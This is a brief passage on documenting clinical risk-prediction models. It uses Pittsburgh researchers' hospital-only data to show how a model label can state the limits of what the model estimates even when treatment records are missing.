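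Some developers could not report how many similar patients had the treatment, because their records don't include it. The Pittsburgh researchers, for example, had no record of which patients received intensive care. But they knew that every patient in their data had been in hospital, so a label could have stated that the model did not estimate anyone's risk of dying at home.
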